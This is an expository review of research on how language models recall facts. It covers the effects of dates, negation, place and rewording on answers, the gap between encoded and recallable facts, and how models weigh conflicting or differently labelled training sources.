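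As this argument predicts, the generic year signal has only a small effect. Both findings can be true if the model combines the year with the rest of the query inside each route and then adds the results of the two routes. In that case, an inspector who listed only what each word contributes separately would miss the step that picks the club.

### When the year comes last, or not at all

The first route works only when the year comes before the name, as it does in all of Niwa and colleagues' queries. In "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", a phrasing many people would use, the tokens of Ronaldo's name come too early to attend to the year, so the model has to rely on the direct route or on something the researchers did not examine. They didn't test this word order because moving the year while keeping the answer at the end gives either a different construction or unusual English,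 and they could not have separated the effect of word order from the effect of odd input.

The study has other substantial limits. Its prompts are all in English and follow one template, and its anchors are all plain years. Larger models may behave differently, but testing them is demanding because the interventions need about 150 times as much computation per example as an ordinary prediction. Like most of the earlier experiments, the study includes only correctly answered queries, so it can't show what goes wrong when a model names Ronaldo's 2020 club for 2010. The prompts also name every subject outright. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) found that recall gets worse when a passage introduces the subject only indirectly, although the drop is smaller in larger models.

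Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found a few attention heads in three older models that mattered for dated facts but not for timeless ones. These heads also responded, though more weakly, to phrases that give the date indirectly, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". Switching off two such heads in Llama 2 7B lowered the average score on dated facts from 29.7% to 25.6% and barely changed the score on timeless facts. In Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, switching off one head lowered the score on dated facts from 35.4% to 26.0%.

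This result differs from the 2% to 5% that Niwa and colleagues found for year-sensitive heads, possibly because the two studies removed different things. Niwa and colleagues deleted only what those heads carried from the subject, while Park and colleagues switched off whole heads, including anything they carried from the year itself. The modest drops suggest that these heads are only one part of the mechanism.

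When a query has no date, the model has to assume one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this assumption in two ways. They asked models for the current year, and they also gave models the beginning "In [year] there" and looked for the first year after which the model preferred "is" or "will" to "was". Across 13 models without chat training, the year implied by the verbs was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

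Supplying a date affects the two measures differently. Across 351 target years, a system prompt (background instructions to the model) changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. It is unclear which of the two, if either, affects the answer to a question like "Who does Ronaldo play for?" Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the assumed year from the facts a model recalls, but got no clear answer. So a chatbot that states today's date correctly may still be recalling facts as of another year.

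### Negation

The word "not" rules out one answer without supplying another. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that eight models had answered correctly, as in "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Individual models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

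In Google's Gemma 3 12B, "not" affects the last position mostly through the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"). The direct path from "not" to the last position has little effect, unlike the direct path for years. Some attention heads then attend less to "Spain", which weakens "Madrid", while other heads maintain the scores of cities in general. Certain MLP neurons also raise the score of a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

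The favoured answer tends to be the same whichever answer the model should avoid, so the mechanism fails most often when the two match. The mechanism can also be too weak. The share of one head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat different account. Given sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", six open models gave the right ending the higher score in only 45% to 58% of cases. Adding "not" still shifted the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Attention in later layers caused some of the errors by bringing back the usual associations. Switching off that attention raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.5% to 67.8%.

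Zhou and colleagues argue that when models process negation correctly, they mainly build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" becomes something close to "solid". They found signs of this in more than 80% of their examples, and signs of suppression in more than 30%. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged which words were related to the phrase. They also point out that "not" favours no particular answer until it combines with another word, which makes it difficult for simple addition to handle, as years are.

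Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role, perhaps because of the questions they used. Ruling out gases leaves solids and liquids, which a model can represent as a concept, but ruling out the capital of Spain leaves every other city in the world, which may be harder to represent that way.

### Place and audience

The right answer to "When does the school year start?" depends on the country. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained small models on news articles, some with each article's web address, country and continent written at the top and some without. It then asked each of 1,700 such questions for two countries, and counted how often the model's ranking of the two answers shifted towards the right one for both countries.

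When the prompt gave the location, models trained without location labels managed this in 6.0% of cases at 1 billion weights and 21.4% at 3 billion. Training with the labels raised these figures to 7.8% and 24.1%. Size helped more than the labels did, but the small gain from the labels shows that information about where a document came from can help a model choose between facts later. The experiment measured only behaviour and did not trace how the models made the choice internally.

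*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal states, using social customs rather than dated facts. One scenario is about whether a host should open a birthday present immediately. In Indonesia, the usual custom is to wait. When the models gave advice freely, naming the country raised the share of answers that matched local custom from 44% to 58% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Qwen 3.5 27B. Of the 75 countries tested, the United States changed the internal state least when named, so the models seem to default to something like an American setting.

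Adding a false description of the custom to the query reduced the matching answers to 18% and 43%. The description supplies a rival answer instead of helping to select a stored one. In Llama, blocking attention to the description returned the share of matching answers to about its earlier level, so the stored information about the custom had not been lost. The experiment traced the path of the description through the model, not that of the country's name, so it is still unknown whether a place affects the answer through two routes, as a year does.

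There is even less evidence about the effect of naming an intended audience. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that models did not adapt their answers when told, for example, to explain gravity to sixth graders. The paper's method adds a vector to the model's activations to represent a group's style and knowledge, and it tailored explanations to groups such as game developers better than prompting did. This shows that changing activations can alter what an explanation includes, but not how the words "for game developers" would do so in an ordinary query. No published experiment appears to trace this.

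## Why can rewording a question change the answer?

Adding a year or the word "not" to a question changes its meaning, so the answer should change too. But models can also change their answers when the meaning stays the same. "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Who is the author of *Emma*?" mean the same thing, but their different tokens can activate different associations in the model.

### How often the wording matters

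In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several versions of each question from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that reused too many of the original words or failed automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. They also turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording rather than chance.

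Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. The least stable models were small Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, for which about 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. For GPT-4.1, the figure ranged from 8% on MATH-500 to 30% on SimpleQA. On the two factual benchmarks, a switch between a wrong answer and no answer also counts as conflicting.

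Average accuracy barely changes when questions are reworded because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen 3 1.7B answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. Its accuracy was also 16.9% when each question was scored by the most common result across its paraphrases, but that result differed from the original one for 23% of the questions.

Faghih and colleagues therefore report two further scores. The "any wording" score is the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, and the "every wording" score is the share it gets right in all of them. Suppose a model is asked four questions in three wordings each, and gets the first right in all three wordings, the second in two, the third in one and the fourth in none. Its average accuracy is 50% (6 of 12 answers), its "any wording" score is 75% (three of four questions) and its "every wording" score is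 25% (one of four).

The gap between the two scores was large on SimpleQA:

| Model | Original wording | Any wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% |

For about 24% of the questions (49.2% minus 25.0%), GPT-4.1 gave the right answer in some wordings and not in others.

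Both scores depend on how many wordings the researchers try. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would get eight out of eight right only 43% of the time. With enough attempts, a model may also guess an answer it doesn't know, especially if few answers are plausible.

Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. When people checked a sample from GSM8K, they disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs. With an average of about eight paraphrases per question, almost half of the questions could have a faulty one if the faults were spread evenly. Faghih and colleagues also tried requiring GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase. The share of GSM8K questions on which the usual result differed from the original one then fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed near 12.7% for GPT-3.5. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain much of the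 slight instability that stronger models show in arithmetic, but not the instability of weaker ones.

The 13 models were no longer the newest when the paper appeared in 2026. Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, so current models may well do better.

Rewording also affects whether a model tries to answer. GPT-3.5 declined 54% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 65% of the paraphrases. One proposed remedy is to have the model paraphrase the question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 39.4% to 41.8% and GPT-3.5's from 9.2% to 12.3%. But GPT-3.5 also declined far fewer questions, so its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

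### Missing facts and unreachable facts

A model that can't answer a question may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

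To test whether a model has encoded a fact, researchers give it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, usually about 100 words, and ask it to continue. A second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Both versions recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training.

To test recall, they remove the Wikipedia text and ask four questions. Two go in the same direction as the article ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?"), and two go in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The model answers each question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers to question $q$, leaving out the few that can't be graded, then

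$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

Here $E_f$ contains the two encoding tests for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ contains the four recall questions.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when answering without thinking, which means writing intermediate text before the answer. For models this large, most errors on this test involved facts that they could reproduce in the right context. Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not answer questions about fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while failed recall caused a growing share of the remaining errors.

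The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tests but all four recall questions. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each recall question, it would pass all four only 81% of the time. The encoding tests may also be too easy if the surrounding text lets the model work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that are hard to guess and turned thinking off for these tests, which should limit this problem.

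These objections have less force when the researchers use the same test to compare popular facts (from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages) with rare ones (from the least-viewed fifth). Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. The largest models' errors on rare facts now seem to come mostly from difficulty with recall, whereas earlier research usually attributed such errors to a lack of storage capacity.

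### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse". A milder form persists in recent models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order in which the article stated the fact, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

Calderon and colleagues then turned the questions into multiple choice. The reversed questions were no longer harder, and for 9 of the 13 models they were slightly easier. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions but could not always recall it in reverse.

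The model could also produce the multiple-choice result without any link from the club to the band. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and use the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club. It could then do the same for the other bands and pick the best match. So the result is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weaker evidence that it has stored it in both directions.

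A similar difference between recognising and producing facts appears during training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. Every model could judge whether a proposed cure was right before it could name the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, the ability to name cures collapsed quickly, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model can therefore seem to have forgotten a fact that it can still recognise. However, as in the multiple-choice test, a question that proposes a cure already includes both the disease and the cure.

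Calderon and colleagues also report no significant difference in recall between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural rephrasings. This may be consistent with the results of Faghih and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distributions of scores, which is much like comparing average accuracy, and average accuracy barely changed in the Faghih study either. Many individual questions may be easier in one wording even if neither wording is harder overall.

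### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from about 9 points to 2. The frontier models still failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

This is surprising at first, because a question about where Oasis first played doesn't seem to need reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the eight answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let a model infer the fact from other facts, or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored. In models designed to think, the eight answers became more consistently right, which counts against the first explanation.

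The researchers favour the last explanation. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. They acknowledge that inference could also produce part of this difference, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

The two explanations may overlap. The text a model writes while thinking becomes part of its input, so that text can supply context the question left out. To answer the reversed question about the Boardwalk club, a model could list bands and try to recall where each first played, which would replace the reversed question with several direct ones.

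Thinking doesn't always make answers steadier. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B with and without it. On TruthfulQA, the usual result differed from the original one on 13.7% of questions without thinking and 9.5% with it. On SimpleQA, thinking raised this share from 15.0% to 20.5%. The model answered only about 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly in either mode, so it probably had few stored answers for thinking to recover.

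### Varied wording in training

Unlike Calderon and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li controlled the training data of the models they tested in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, with details such as date of birth, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had therefore read about everyone in the test but had never seen a question about them.

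Models trained on one biography per person, all in a fixed format, could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in varying order, answered about 97% correctly. The facts were the same in both cases, so the varied wording determined whether a model could use them outside the original text.

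Allen-Zhu and Li then looked for each fact in the models' internal vectors. After training on varied biographies, they could read a person's employer from the vector at the person's name. After training on a single version of each biography, the employer mostly became readable only later in the text, once the model had processed other details about the person. Such a model can still complete the biography, because the earlier sentences supply those details. But a question such as "Who does this person work for?" supplies only the name. In the usual account of recall, the model first loads a person's attributes at the last token of the name, so an employer linked to the rest of the biography would not be among them.

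This fits the results for rare facts, because a popular fact probably appears in the training corpus in many wordings and a rare one in only a few. But page views are only a rough guide to how many wordings a fact appears in, and OpenAI and Google haven't published the training corpora of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

In the experiments, varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one biography each. So whether a model can answer a question about someone may depend partly on documents about other people. A search for the training material behind the answer would miss these documents if it were limited to pages that mention the person.

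The wording of the answer also matters. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English web text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. Each model took a multiple-choice science test in its own language. The standard way to score such a test is to check which answer option, in its exact wording, the model gives the highest probability. Scored this way, the English model got 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%, at 1 billion weights. When the models had to write their own answers, the English one got 33.1% and the Spanish one 33.2%.

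Translation can lose information, and matching written answers against a key is a crude measure, so equal scores don't prove that the models had exactly the same knowledge. But the researchers also found score differences between two English models, one of them trained on text translated into Spanish and back. In both comparisons, the gaps shrank when the researchers tried several phrasings of every option and kept the most probable phrasing of each.

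### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for an explanation in the model's internal states. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors that a model computes at some layer for two wordings of a question, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$ be the difference between them. The gradient $\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)$ describes how the log probability of an answer $y$ responds to small changes in the vector. If the rest of the model behaves roughly like a straight line between the two vectors, then

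$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, which gives the bound:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

If the product on the right is small, rewording can't change the probability much.

Liu and Chu computed both factors for 11 models with up to about 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates that worded the same request differently. In Llama 3.2 3B, the length of $\Delta h$ rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient became smaller, but the product of the two still increased. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. In their view, language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent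 prompts apart.

A large upper bound does not explain a large change in the answer, because the bound ignores the direction of $\Delta h$. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and $\Delta h$ has length 70. The bound is then 7, which would allow the probability of an answer to change by a factor of about 1,100. But if the two vectors are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the probability hardly changes. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the typical change would be about 0.13, or a factor of 1.14. The bound also relies on the straight-line approximation, which may not hold when $\Delta h$ is large.

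The growth of $\Delta h$ could also simply come from the length of the vectors, which tends to increase with depth because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Two vectors of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ are $r\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$ apart. At an angle of 10 degrees, this distance is 0.17 for vectors of length 1 and 70 for vectors of length 400. Liu and Chu rescaled all vectors to length 1 before measuring distances in the image classifier, but used raw distances for the language models, so the comparison is not fair.

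This objection applies less to the product than to $\Delta h$ alone, because layers rescale the vectors they read. The same small change therefore has less effect on a longer vector, and the gradient shrinks roughly as the vector grows. The product still rose with depth, so greater length is probably not the full explanation. Measuring distances between the rescaled vectors would help settle the question.

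Liu and Chu also found that models with a higher average bound tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But they compared models only within the same family, and each family had just two or three models.

Their steering test is more direct. They ran the model on one wording, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other wording, and compared the output with that of an ordinary run on the other wording. In Qwen 1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

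The test confirms that the replaced vector carries much of the effect of the wording. But replacing it removes the whole difference between the two vectors, its direction as well as its length. The larger effect in later layers would also be expected in any model, because less computation remains in which the two runs could diverge. One way to show that distance itself causes the sensitivity would have been to move the vector the same distance in directions unrelated to the rewording and check whether the answer changed as much.

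### A feature that responds to how a question is framed

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked for a specific internal cause of changed answers in MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, rephrasing changed the model's answer in 14.6% of cases.

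In one case, a model looking at the same image answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a clear yes and "Is pleural fluid present?" with a weak no, though both questions ask about fluid around the lungs. The log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" fell from 8.75 to −0.625. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, revealed a feature in layer 17 whose activation rose from 0 for the first question to 268 for the second.

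They removed this change from the model's activations for the second question and let the model continue. The difference between "yes" and "no" rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which reversed 28% of the original drop of 9.375 and changed the answer back to yes. The same procedure with ten other features recovered 8% on average. But the researchers had picked those ten from features that barely changed between the two questions, so there was little to remove. A fairer comparison would use other features that changed a lot.

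It is also unclear what the feature represents. In a separate test on a single image, with four questions of each type, the feature was strongly active when the question asked whether a collapsed lung was present and inactive when it asked whether one could be ruled out. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore suggest that it tracks whether a question asks about the presence or absence of a finding. But that does not explain why the feature was inactive for one of the two questions about fluid, or why it went from 0 to 140 between "Is there evidence of mass?" and "Can you see a tumor?", since all four questions ask about presence. It may respond to a mixture of vocabulary and sentence structure that has no simple name.

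The researchers then trained small additions to the model to make its answers more consistent. When they rewarded only consistency, the model learned to say yes to everything. Rewarding correct answers as well reduced the rate of changed answers from 14.6% to 4.4%, with no significant loss of accuracy. As with editing facts, the changes worked better outside the layers where researchers could see the effect. Additions to layers 0 to 10 reduced the average shift between "yes" and "no" by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19, around the feature.

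### Tracing a change of opinion

A model's stated opinions can also shift with wording, even though there is no right answer to recall. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four open models to rate their agreement with up to 239 policy statements from 1 to 7. One was that organisers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The researchers rewrote the statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning, for example by using the passive voice or starting with "It is the vaccination certificate that...".

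Rewording a statement typically shifted Gemma 3 4B's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the type of rewrite. Repeating the same wording shifted it by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so random variation does not explain the effect. Switching to a different policy shifted it by more than 2 points. The larger models' ratings varied less, partly because they stayed closer to neutral. Some of the shifts may be reasonable. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that..." suggests a contrast with other documents, which could slightly change what the statement conveys.

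To find out where the shift occurs, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the model's run on the original statement into its run on the rewritten one and measured how much of the original rating returned. Copying the full output of a middle or late layer at the last position restored the most. Copying only the output of the layer's attention or MLP part restored much less. The pattern was similar across types of rewrite, including those that reversed the meaning.

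These results show where patching can undo the shift, but not where the shift begins. By the later layers, the vector at the last position already combines the effects of everything the model has read, so replacing it would restore the original rating no matter where the difference arose. To find the origin, researchers would have to copy activations at the words that differ between the two versions. The versions often have different numbers of tokens, so there is no obvious way to pair their positions, which is why Huang and colleagues patched only the last one.

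## What prevails when training sources disagree?

Web pages disagree about when a composer was born, whether a food is healthy and how long to boil an egg. Training has no step for deciding which page is right. The model only learns to predict the next token on each page, so a wrong page changes the weights in the same way as a right one.

### Eighty pages against twenty

Suppose 100 pages in a training corpus contain the words "A hard-boiled egg takes about". On 80 of them the next word is "ten", and on 20 it is "twelve". If nothing earlier on the page separates the two groups, the model has to make the same prediction for all 100. Let $p$ be the probability of "ten" and $1-p$ the probability of "twelve". The average loss is then

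$$L(p) = -0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest at $p = 0.8$, where it is about 0.50. A model that gave "ten" a probability of 99% would have a lower loss on the 80 pages but a much higher loss on the other 20, which would raise its average loss to 0.93.

The updates to the weights balance at the same point. Each "ten" page raises the score of "ten" relative to "twelve" in proportion to $1-p$, and each "twelve" page lowers it in proportion to $p$. At $p = 0.8$, the updates from the 80 "ten" pages and the 20 "twelve" pages cancel out, because 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8.

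With no other information, a model's predicted probabilities tend towards the frequencies in its training corpus. A page that 50 other sites have copied counts 51 times, unless the developers remove duplicates. If "ten" is the most probable answer and "twelve" has a probability of 20%, a program that always picks the most probable token will answer "ten" every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will answer "twelve" one time in five.

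A cue in the query can reverse this. Suppose the word "stovetop" appears earlier on 15 of the 20 "twelve" pages, but on only 4 of the 80 "ten" pages. Then

$$P(\text{twelve} \mid \text{stovetop}) = \frac{15}{15 + 4} \approx 0.79$$

Without the word "stovetop", the probability of "twelve" is 5 in 81, or about 6%. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg "on the stovetop" will probably get "twelve", the minority answer, although the word has no bearing on which time is right.

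Real models don't keep counts like these, and they pool information across sentences that are only roughly similar. But an experiment with evenly balanced conflicts gave roughly the result this arithmetic predicts. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, further trained four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, two biographies disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3 4B gave them 0.36 and 0.37. Without a conflict, the single answer got 0.60 to 0.66. Paraphrasing the question produced both answers in 48% to just over 65% of cases, so the models had kept both versions.

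The conflict showed up only in GPT-2 XL's late layers. Up to about layer 40 of 48, the model became steadily more certain of its prediction, just like a comparison model trained without the contradictions. After that, GPT-2 XL became less certain. Pham and colleagues found no attention heads that resolve conflicts in general. Replacing the output of one attention layer with that of the comparison model changed the answer in 21% of cases for invented people, but in only 9% for real people and events.

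### Errors that agree with each other

The right answer can be the most common one even if most pages are wrong. If 40 out of 100 pages give the right answer and the other 60 are split evenly among 12 errors, the right answer appears on 40% of pages and each error on 5%. A model that simply copies these frequencies will usually appear to favour the truth.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do more than copy the frequencies in their training data. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50% of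 the combined probability.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, it was 48.8%, just below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights showed the same pattern, with shares of about 55% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for consistent ones. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the one error that appeared in the corpus, as earlier research typically did, the share rose from 59.0% to 77.6%. Much of the apparent preference for truth therefore came from support for wrong answers being divided among many different errors.

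When incorrect solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model usually preferred the more frequent solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors were less harmful. With four randomly wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct solution still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

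A model can learn a consistent false rule in the same way as a true one, but it can't predict a random error from the problem. Krestnikov suggested that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but no longer presents this as an established mechanism after two experiments failed to support it. In one exception to the main result, models slightly favoured the true rule over a false one that changed only the first multiplication in a problem.

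The advantage that correct answers have in mathematics may not extend far beyond it. A correct sum follows from the problem, but nothing determines a person's date of birth in that way, so the right date is as hard to predict as a wrong one. A model may have no basis for choosing between dates except how often each appears and what kind of text it appears in.

### Does a model learn which sources are reliable?

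Some kinds of text have more effect than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. In one experiment, each person had five newspaper-style biographies giving one set of facts and five novel-style biographies giving another. After training, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of test statements. The figure was 60.7% for newspapers over social media and 59.5% for good spelling over poor spelling.

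The results behind these averages vary widely by type of fact. The newspaper version won for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. When the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the average hardly changed, but the figure fell to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university subjects. So style matters on average, but it poorly predicts which version of a particular fact will prevail.

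Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text predict agreement with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they added biographies that named no newspaper, and varied how often these supported each group. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group. When the two groups had equal support, the model favoured neither. When one group had more, the model favoured that group's claims even about the people with no added biographies. The researchers could also reverse the original preference for newspapers over novels by adding nine biographies that supported the novels' facts for every one that supported the newspapers'. Because the model prefers sources that agree with the majority, it would also favour a source that repeats a popular error.

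Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as source names, so the model could not have any existing associations with them. They trained Pythia 2.8B in two stages, using 4,000 famous people:

1. The model saw definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is the source's tag and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. Separate documents contained questions and answers about xyz. For one tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. For the other, they never did.
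2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Over 20 runs, it did better on those that had come with the reliable tag, by a small but statistically clear margin. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from each source. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights. When the tags were uninformative in the first stage, the model treated them alike.

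Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations during questions could not identify which tag an alias had come with. The model therefore seems to have used the source mainly when it learned the definition, rather than storing the tag and using it when answering. If so, someone who inspects the activations behind an answer may find the fact but no sign of the source's reliability. However, this result depends on the format, since the classifiers did succeed when the definitions put the alias before the tag.

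Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some support for one possible mechanism, in which learning a definition also helps the model answer the matching questions because both require similar weight changes. The changes were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. The researchers don't consider this a full explanation, and they could not explain why the model did even better on one test with a third, new tag than with the reliable one.

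### Source labels

Developers can also label sources deliberately. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed useful biographies of invented people with junk and measured how much information from the useful biographies a model could store. The junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens and described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them.

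| Times each useful fact appeared | Loss of capacity without a label | Loss with a label on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | not reported |

All losses are measured against a model trained on each useful fact 100 times and no junk. The label was a single special token at the start of each useful text, with no explanation of its meaning. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. The experiment shows that a label can help a model select what to store, but it doesn't test which of two conflicting claims a model will repeat, because the junk never contradicted the useful facts.

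Web addresses are a natural label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites Apple's chief executive Tim Cook, who appears in both biographies and jokes about no longer cooking. Putting the address at the start of each page improved models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from grouping pages by source rather than from recognising a reputable name.

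The evidence on explicit quality ratings is more mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with URLs matched one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores did speed up training if they were fine-grained enough. Both studies measured general performance, so they don't show whether labels make a model's output more likely to follow the better source when sources disagree.

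When conflicting sources are in the prompt, a model can compare them directly, but it doesn't do so reliably. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favoured the trustworthy source. Llama models tended to favour whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

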